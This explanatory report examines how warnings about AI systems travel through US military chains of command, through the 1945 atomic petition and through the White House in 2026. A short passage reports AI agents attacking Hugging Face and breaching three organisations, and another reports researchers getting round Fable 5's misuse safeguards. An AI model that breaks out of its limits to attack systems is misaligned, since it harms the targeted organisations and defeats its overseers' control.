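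These patterns come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the players already knew more about AI than the general public, and many worked or were training in the field. The groups that booked a game included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities, but the paper doesn't list government among them. The games are therefore poor evidence of how ministers would behave, and the paper doesn't measure whether playing changed anyone's beliefs or later decisions. The facilitators do report that their own views changed. For example, they grew much more worried that an AI race could lead to war.

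Players also absorb the assumptions of a game's designers. In Intelligence Rising, research leads towards AI that transforms society as deeply as farming or steam power did, and players can slow this but seldom stop it. Bengio and colleagues' safety report also treats a plateau in AI progress as plausible, and an official who had played only this game would have no practice in dealing with one. The Federation of American Scientists lists more wargaming among its options for the US government, and the variety of its scenarios, which range from misuse by terrorists to loss of control, would help.

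Exercises could be most useful for finding out whether a warning leads to a decision. A ministry could give its staff the engineer's finding without saying who should handle it, then record who calls the utilities and how long it takes. If it ran the exercise with several teams and briefed only half of them on AI beforehand, it could also see whether the briefing changed what they did. The teams would still act more boldly than a real ministry, because they wouldn't have to face a developer angry about a delayed product.

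## What happens to a technical warning inside a military chain of command?

Armies train their officers to act quickly on reports from below. A technical objection is also a report, but acting on it usually means stopping or waiting. In the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War), most of the offices that handle such objections can't make anyone stop or wait.

### Who can stop a system

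Suppose the engineer from the water pump case works in a programme office, the team that buys and develops a system for the military. The model is about to go onto a command network, and she first tells her programme manager about the problem. He can postpone delivery or order a fix, but his superiors judge him largely on cost and schedule, so a delay hurts him more than almost anyone else. If he disagrees with her, her finding may be recorded only as a line in a test report.

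Another official has to sign an Authorization to Operate before the software can run on the network. This official can refuse, or attach conditions such as cutting the model off from the internet. Few people at working level have as much power to stop a system. But the official's main concern is cyber security, and he may think the model's behaviour is somebody else's responsibility.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also reports on major weapons programmes. Congress created the office in 1983 because it doubted that the services were testing their own weapons honestly. By law the director can give his views to the secretary without anyone's approval, and a major programme can't go into full production until he has reported on realistic tests. The secretary can then buy the weapon even if it performed badly. Military lawyers review new weapons under the law of war, but a weapon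 that works poorly is usually still lawful.

| Who | Power to delay or stop | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Test engineer | None, can only report | Needs her manager to pass the finding on |
| Programme manager | Can delay his own system | Answers for cost and schedule |
| Official who authorises network software | Can refuse or set conditions | Superiors can press him to accept another office's approval |
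| Operational test director | Can hold up full production until he has reported | Can't veto a weapon that tests badly |
| Military lawyers | Can object that a weapon is unlawful | Don't decide whether a lawful risk is worth taking |
| Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Can refuse some autonomous weapons | The deputy secretary can waive most of the review |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, science boards | None, can only advise | Depend on the secretary's interest |
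| Combatant commander | Can restrict or decline to use a system | Can't cancel the programme |
| Secretary and deputy secretary | Can stop almost anything or overrule an objection | Must obey statutes |

The commander has great authority over how his forces use a system, but he gets involved late, after several offices have signed off on it. He may reasonably take their signatures as evidence that the system works. He won't see the engineer's figure of 9 in 30 unless someone attached it to the paperwork.

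### The review of autonomous weapons

In 2012, Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09, the first American policy on autonomy in weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) recounts. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action.

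The 2023 version requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before it enters service. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The department's announcement, reprinted in ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described this review as an addition to ordinary testing and mentioned exemptions. One exemption covers weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under human supervision, because the missiles could hit before a person decides to fire.

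Outsiders can hardly tell whether the review has ever stopped anything. Breaking Defense reported that, according to the Pentagon, no system had yet needed to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous enough and lethal, or the department had waived the review. Later statements were more ambiguous. The deputy secretary can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need", but not the legal review.

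The engineer's model wouldn't have come before these officials at all, because the 2023 version excludes cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the aim is to keep pace with AI systems that change quickly. A yearly review could tighten a rule that had fallen behind, but the memorandum also aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after Trump signed it, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how he would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

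Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of the military's guidance on choosing targets, approved in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The revision also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Still, guidance that expects operators to monitor actions started by AI will give less support to a tester who objects that a system leaves its operator too little time to think.

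### Fewer testers

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, and ended its contractor support. He wrote that some of its work was redundant and not required by law, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

The director kept his legal powers, but he can report only what his staff have time to find. Hegseth could answer that the services run most of the tests, so the country loses only a second check. How much that matters depends on how often the second check catches faults the services missed. Suppose a service's own testers miss a serious fault 20 percent of the time and the independent office misses it 30 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it 6 percent of the time. The chance of missing it returns to 20 percent for a programme the office no longer has the staff to examine.

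Outside scientists also lost some of their access. In 2025 the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees, saying it wanted fresh thinking, and in January 2026 it merged the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. These boards had no power to stop a system, but their members could raise technical doubts with senior officials without having a programme or a promotion to protect. One board may do this as well as two, and its new members may be as frank as the old ones, though the dismissals could make them more cautious.

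### What the January 2026 strategy says

Hegseth signed the Department of War (2026) AI strategy on 9 January. In it he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean that a system pursues the goals its designers intended. That is the natural reading here, although in an official memorandum the word could also mean agreement between offices.

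He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with network authorisations, contracting and hiring. The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, is to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Under the 2023 directive, Michael is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, so he has to judge whether a weapon needs more caution while leading the effort to remove whatever slows AI down.

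The board can't waive the operational testing that the law requires for major programmes, or the rules on AI security and assessment that Congress put into the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Courtney discusses those rules alongside the strategy in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. But several of the checks in the table, including Directive 3000.09 and the procedure for legal review, exist only as department policy. The law of war would still apply even if they were waived. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review, and Hegseth's memorandum leaves open whether the new board could also do so.

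The strategy's deadlines and reporting requirements favour speed. An office that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. The leaders of the main AI projects report monthly, focusing on deployment speed, and the department ranks other AI projects by speed and impact. Hegseth does not ask for a count of errors or unresolved objections. His deputy could learn from these reports that a system was late, but not that an engineer had a good reason for delaying it.

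Hegseth and Michael have serious reasons for wanting speed. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) cites Michael's view that the department has historically used too little AI. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called barriers such as testing "operational risks". When a useful tool reaches troops two years late, nobody holds an inquiry into how the delay harmed them.

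But whether speed is worth the risk depends on the system. Suppose a month of testing would delay benefits worth $10 million. A tool that drafts supply forms might have a 10 percent chance of a failure costing $5 million. That is an expected loss of $500,000, so the month isn't worth it even if testing would remove the whole risk. If the tool picks out ships to board, a failure might cost $10 billion. Even a 1 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $100 million, ten times the cost of waiting. Hegseth's stated preference for speed applies to the whole department, which uses both kinds of tool.

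Some newer plans replace part of the testing with experience in the field. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September 2026, is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as promising that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the military buys in large numbers. They have a point, because a weapon can pass every test on a quiet range and still fail in the field.

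Rare failures seldom show up in a few exercises, just as the shuttle's 24 safe flights were weak evidence that the next would be safe. A system would have to be used about 600 times without attacking the wrong target before testers could be 95 percent confident that it does so less than once in 200 uses. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a single joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. The people who want to use a system would then also be evaluating it, which is the same problem that worried Congress in 1983.

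### Advice, obedience and promotion

American law separates military advice from command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is the president's principal military adviser but commands no forces. Orders go from the president to the defence secretary and then to the combatant commanders. In the political scientist Peter Feaver's phrase, civilians have "a right to be wrong", and officers learn to give frank advice before a decision and then to carry out the decision if it is lawful, even if they think it foolish.

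Officers are expected to raise objections before a decision and carry it out once it is made. This norm protects democracy, since an army that obeyed only the policies it agreed with would be governing the country. But testers keep finding new evidence about AI systems after the decision. If the department replaces a model every month, a tester may find the worst fault a week after the commander has approved the system. She then has to reopen a settled question, which can look like disloyalty even when she has only just discovered the fault.

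Officers also notice what happens to people who speak up. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defence secretary publicly dismissed the estimate. Shinseki served out his term, and news of his intended successor had leaked the year before. But many people remember him as a general sacked for his honesty, and that belief may affect later officers more than what actually happened.

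More recently, in February 2025, Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he didn't want lawyers to be roadblocks. That August he dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, the agency's preliminary assessment had found that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while President Trump was saying they had destroyed it. The Pentagon gave no detailed reason for the dismissal, so the assessment may not have been the cause, but an analyst with an unwelcome finding could easily assume that it was.

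Ordinary career incentives also discourage warnings, though more subtly. Officers must win promotion or eventually leave, and Army senior raters can give the top mark to fewer than half of the officers they rate at a given rank. An officer near the middle may miss the top mark because of a slight doubt about whether she is a team player. Most officers also change jobs every two or three years, so a programme manager who delays a system takes the blame himself, but one who lets it proceed may have moved on by the time it fails.

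An officer whose superiors don't act on her warning can take it outside the chain of command. Federal law protects service members who take a concern to Congress or an inspector general, but her colleagues may still see it as a betrayal, and if the facts are classified, she has to be careful whom she tells.

### False reporting in the US Army

Even an objection that nobody suppresses has to compete with reports that everyone knows are unreliable. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College argued that Army officers routinely sign false statements. They cited an earlier count in which company commanders had 297 days of mandatory training to fit into 256 available days. A commander could complete at most 86 percent of the training, yet units still reported that they had met the requirements.

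Wong and Gerras talked with officers of many ranks. Some described signing off on training that nobody had done, which they called "checking the box" or giving superiors what they wanted. One officer had changed the recorded distance between an explosion and a lieutenant, because the rules on head injuries would otherwise have taken the lieutenant away from a unit that needed him. He thought he was protecting his soldiers. Wong and Gerras use the term "ethical fading" for how people stop seeing such choices as moral.

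Unlike Downs's climbers, who distort messages to get ahead, these officers faced requirements that nobody could meet, and their superiors had often signed the same forms a few years before. A false report saved time and seemed to hurt nobody. The harm comes when a report matters, because a commander who receives a hundred reports that everything is fine can't tell which ones somebody checked.

The discussions can't show how common false reports are, and most of the examples concern routine paperwork. An officer who would invent a training record might never hide a fault in a weapon. But the study suggests that if the Pentagon responded to an AI failure by requiring all analysts to certify that they had verified the chatbot's output, those without time to check might sign anyway. Their commanders would then trust the output more than if there had been no form.

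Wong and Gerras wanted the Army to cut its requirements and to accept honest reports that a unit had missed some. Their proposal supports part of Hegseth's campaign. A few checks that people carry out may be safer than many they only sign for, provided someone reviews each check before dropping it.

### The atomic scientists in 1945

Secrecy can slow a warning even when everyone who handles it behaves properly. In June 1945 a committee of scientists on the atomic bomb project in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off a nuclear arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited site first. In July Leo Szilard, a member of the committee, organised a petition in which he and 69 others asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the president had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

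| Date in 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning |
| 11 June | Franck's committee finished its report |
| 12 June | Franck and Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago project, left the report at Stimson's office |
| 16 June | A panel of four scientists, including Compton, wrote that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war |
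| 21 June | The Interim Committee confirmed its advice |
| 17 July | Szilard finished the petition |
| 19 July | He gave it to Compton |
| 24 July | Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols |
| 25 July | The War Department ordered the use of the bomb |
| Last week of July | Nichols passed the petition to General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project |
| 1 August | Groves's office sent it to Stimson's office, which filed it |
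| 6 August | The United States bombed Hiroshima |

Franck's report reached Stimson's office in a day, but the Interim Committee had given its advice eleven days earlier. Compton attached a letter pointing out that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. There is no good evidence that Stimson read the report, and none that Truman did.

The petition took 13 days to reach Stimson's office, and the order to use the bomb went out on the sixth day. Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany or at sea throughout, and almost certainly never saw the petition. The Interim Committee's secretary, Gordon Arneson, explained in 1946 that officials had already considered the question and saw no useful purpose in sending it on.

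Arneson's reason is easy to understand. Four eminent physicists had looked for a workable demonstration and found none, and the petition contained no new technical fact. It probably wouldn't have changed Truman's mind. But the scientists had addressed it to the president, so the decision to withhold it wasn't Arneson's to make. The petition had also reached Stimson's office only through Groves, who had spent three years trying to get the bomb ready for use.

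Szilard could hardly avoid the official route, because secrecy kept him from publishing the petition or lobbying Congress. Secrecy also weakened his argument, because the signatories didn't know what the government had learned from decoded Japanese messages or how planners estimated the losses from an invasion. An official could fairly call them uninformed, even though officials had decided not to tell them. The petition stayed secret until 1961.

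### Need to know

American officials need both a security clearance and a "need to know" to read classified information. The second means that someone in the government has decided they require the information for an official task. If an engineer's finding goes into a classified assessment of a military AI system, she may never learn what became of it, even if she has a clearance, because curiosity about the outcome doesn't count as a need to know.

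This removes the easiest check on a garbled message. If somebody changed "9 of 30 runs" to "routinely", or left out the password file, the engineer would spot the error in seconds, but she isn't allowed to read the message. An official could send her only the sentence that describes her finding and ask whether it is accurate, which would often disclose very little.

If she hears nothing back, she also can't tell whether the commander fixed the fault, rejected her finding because of better information, misunderstood it or never received it. Some experts will conclude that nobody listened and go to the press, and others will give up, although a few of them may have persuaded someone.

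There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a public warning that a weapon misidentifies targets in fog would tell an enemy when to attack. But *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a Pentagon memorandum that blames outdated rules on classifying and declassifying information for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. In response, the department will test using AI to help manage classification. That may release some information sooner, but if the software labels a warning too strictly, fewer people will be able to notice the mistake.

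### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

A false intelligence report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship circulated much more easily than Szilard's petition. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the report spread through the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) summarises it clearly in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

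An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot for intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Officials looked more closely only shortly before the operation, and they called it off after discovering the chatbot's role.

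This was uncertainty absorption with a machine at the start of the chain. The commanders received a conclusion in a familiar format, so they had reason to believe that trained people had weighed the evidence. How much this matters depends on how often the source makes mistakes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ships on the route carries such components. A careful team of analysts flags 90 percent of those ships and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, so a flagged ship has about a 90 percent chance of carrying the components. If a chatbot also flags 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the others, the chance is only about 8 percent. A commander who reads the same sentence from either source can't tell which figure applies unless the report identifies its source.

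The report also met both of Dahl's conditions for a warning that leads to action. It was specific, naming a ship and a cargo, and it reached receptive commanders, who were fighting a war partly over nuclear weapons. The conditions help explain why leaders act on a warning, but a warning can meet both and still be false.

No public account gives the number of hours the report took to get from the analyst to the aircraft crews, so its speed can't be compared exactly with the petition's 13 days. The clearer difference is in the checks along the way. As far as anyone has reported, the analyst didn't need consent from any office that might have questioned the false report. An engineer who wants to delay an AI system usually needs the consent of people who have promised to deliver it. She also has to prove that the danger is real, whereas the commanders assumed the report about the ship was sound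 until somebody showed otherwise.

One reason for this difference is that a real shipment of weapons parts at sea would dock before an intelligence system that needed ten signatures could respond. A check did eventually work, because someone looked again while there was still time. Knowing who that was and what made them suspicious could help other commands do the same.

### What remains unconfirmed

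The dozens of retellings of the ship story all go back to CNN's four unnamed sources, so they don't make it better established. Some have also changed the details. The headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* replaces components with "nuclear arms on board" and names the US Army as the force that nearly boarded the ship. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* is more careful about how many sources support each claim.

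| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two unnamed sources |
| Aircraft were already in the air | Two unnamed sources |
| The report was "entirely false" | One unnamed source |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in American intelligence | One unnamed source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN couldn't determine it |
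| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | Unknown |
| What checks people made before the report went out | Unknown |

The Pentagon and the special operations command in Hawaii, where the intelligence about the manifest originated, didn't respond to CNN. Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, didn't immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Among the accounts, only The Maritime Executive reports that the ship continued its voyage. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and China might have answered a boarding with only a protest.

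No one can say that Hegseth's strategy caused the mistake, since the analyst might have used a chatbot without it. But according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, some intelligence officials told CNN that rapid adoption of AI pushes analysts to produce work faster. Several sources cited in Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools too much.

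The scale of use makes even rare errors important. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million led to a serious error that nobody noticed, there would already have been dozens. Commands use different tools under different rules, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that they have no common standard for verifying the tools' output.

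The Pentagon does have a stricter rule for software. Under instructions that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and record which models and versions they used. A person must also approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). An intelligence report could carry a similar record in one line, such as "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, and no analyst has confirmed it." Wong and Gerras would expect busy analysts to start pasting in a more reassuring line, so a supervisor would also have to check a few reports against the evidence each week.

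## How did warnings about frontier AI reach the White House in 2026?

Most of the people whose warnings about frontier AI (the most capable models) reached the White House in 2026 ran large companies. They could phone a cabinet secretary or sit beside the Speaker of the House at dinner, so they bypassed most of the layers of hierarchy between a test engineer and a defence secretary. Journalists reconstructed many of these conversations from anonymous sources. The letters, orders and launch dates are much better documented, so the timing of each decision is more certain than the reasons for it.

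### April: Mythos and the banks

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too good at hacking to release to the public. The company said Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before other developers built similar models.

The Miami Herald cites an unnamed company official as saying that Anthropic had already briefed government officials on the model's full capabilities before the launch. They included staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps secure everything from banks to power plants. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also discussed AI safety by telephone with the heads of large technology companies about a week before the launch, according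 to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, which relays a CNBC report.

On the day of the launch, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to make sure that the banks knew about Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, which helps explain how Bessent gathered them so fast. In Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), some sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser,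 confirmed the meeting on television, so the evidence that it took place doesn't depend on unnamed sources.

Anthropic's warning was about software in general. Bloomberg notes that none of the examples Anthropic published dealt specifically with banks, although one browser attack could have exposed data from a victim's bank. Bessent took it as a warning about the financial system, probably because banks had already warned him of a threat to it. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that Bessent became more active in AI policy after financial institutions told him that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure open to attack. They were particularly worried about the Federal Reserve's payment systems, which banks use to send each other money.

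One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 trillion each working day. The private alternatives can't handle all of that. Suppose a one-day outage cost the economy only 0.1 percent of the payments it delayed, or $4.6 billion. A $10 million precaution would be worth taking if it lowered the chance of an outage by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Asking a few bankers to check their defences cost so little that Bessent didn't have to settle whether Anthropic was exaggerating.

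Mueller's sources are also unnamed, and the banks had some self-interest. They have warned that letting more non-bank companies into the payment systems adds to the risk, and some of those companies compete with them. But Bessent could check the banks' claims with the Federal Reserve, whose examiners know the banks' operations well.

Anthropic had briefed CISA too, with much less effect. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) cites two sources who said the agency still had no access to Mythos two weeks after the launch. Congress was further behind. Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in late April, in what Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes as one of the first such briefings for lawmakers.

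On 17 April, ten days after the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The company was then fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in court. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* quotes a Trump adviser as saying that, because so many people were complaining, the matter had been "elevated to Susie" so that she could hear Amodei out and decide how much to believe. Both sides called the meeting productive, but neither announced a decision. Another official complained that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

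Officials who suspected that Anthropic's warning was a sales pitch could check it against other sources. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the previous October, said this warning was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). An official learns more from a known sceptic's alarm than from a campaigner's, for the reason Crawford and Sobel gave. UK AISI also tested Mythos and called it a "step up" from earlier models, though it said only that the model could exploit systems with weak security.

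### The executive order of 2 June

Mueller credits Bessent with steering the administration away from its hands-off approach and helping shape an executive order on AI. President Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but postponed it. He said the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump reportedly changed his mind after phone calls from Sacks and other technology industry leaders.

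Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June, 56 days after the Mythos launch. An earlier draft had called for 90 days' access to developers' advanced models before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the final text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after classified tests, whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. Taking part is voluntary, and the scheme gives no agency the power to require a licence.

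The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The warnings about payments help explain why a finance ministry was given this unusual job.

The order was a fairly direct response to the danger from hacking that Anthropic and the banks had described. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, Fortune (2026) reports, perhaps partly because it required so little of them. A developer in a hurry to release a dangerous model could decline to take part. If the reports about Sacks are right, the people who weakened the order had the same kind of access to the president and his cabinet as the people who had wanted it.

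### June: a call about something else

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, but had stronger safeguards against misuse. Amazon's researchers found a way round those safeguards and told Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day. He also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

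The day after Jassy's call, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Just after 5 p.m. the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring it from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to users abroad, or to foreign nationals anywhere, without government approval. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

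Lutnick's stated reason differed from Jassy's concern. He wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He took no such action against any other developer.

Whether it made sense to act against Anthropic alone depends on what the method let people do. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials believed the method opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If they were right, Fable 5 posed a danger that other public models didn't. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, some from competitors, could do everything Fable 5 had done in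 Amazon's tests. If so, an attacker could just switch to one of those, and withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost none of the expected loss. Jassy's wider concern would then have been the more important part of what he said.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in its own conclusion. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. But the letter also asked for the restrictions to end, so many signatories may have cared more about the precedent than the test results. Amazon hasn't helped settle the matter, because it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments.

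Jassy was a credible messenger because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from bad news about Fable 5, although Amazon also sells its own AI models. The investment is also a reason to be careful with the story, which comes partly from people familiar with Amazon. They might want to show that Jassy hadn't singled out a company Amazon partly owns, and the report of his caution about all frontier models fits that purpose. It may still be true, but nobody has published a record of the call.

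The call may also have been only the trigger. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. This dispute explains why Lutnick wrote about foreign intelligence better than Jassy's call does. It also better explains why he included Mythos 5, since Amazon's finding was about Fable 5.

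Accounts of that Friday also conflict. The official who spoke to Fox Business blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, and another source said the company had dismissed the government's concerns. Someone close to Anthropic replied that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, that officials had given them no details and that they had never refused to fix anything. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the June order. But the government had until 1 August to design the order's review scheme, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

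On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but stops more harmless requests. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

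By then the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, according to a report in The Information that Mueller mentions. Jassy's concern about other developers may therefore have had some effect, though OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order.

### July to September: from the incidents to the accord

The next warning was in the news, so nobody had to take it to the White House. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by 5 August the White House was working with companies on safety measures it kept secret, while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" strategy.

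The public argument grew over the following weeks with a letter from employees of AI companies, a widely read post by Jacob Coxon, and Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for slower development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and also wanted governments to jointly create new forms of oversight. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the fear of catastrophe and said safety was a matter for the companies, according to Reporter.gr's *Οι πλούσιοι και ισχυροί που ήταν παρόντες στο δείπνο Τραμπ–Σι*, which relays the Washington Post. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the confidential framework for reviewing models under the June order.

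On 24 September Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The guest list included Altman, Huang, Bessent and Lutnick, according to Lowenkron and Sullivan's *Tech titans, Trump fete China's Xi Jinping at lavish state dinner*. The Irish Times' *Trump-Xi dinner guests included Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and more* (2026) reports that Trump didn't mention AI in his speech and that he regards worry about it mostly as a branding problem.

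Meta head Mark Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns over AI regulation. Zuckerberg then suggested to Huang that the big developers agree on a set of principles before their next meeting with Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped recruit them. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) describes these events without mentioning the employees' letter or Amodei's essay. It relies on Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026), which cites a single unnamed source for Zuckerberg's role.

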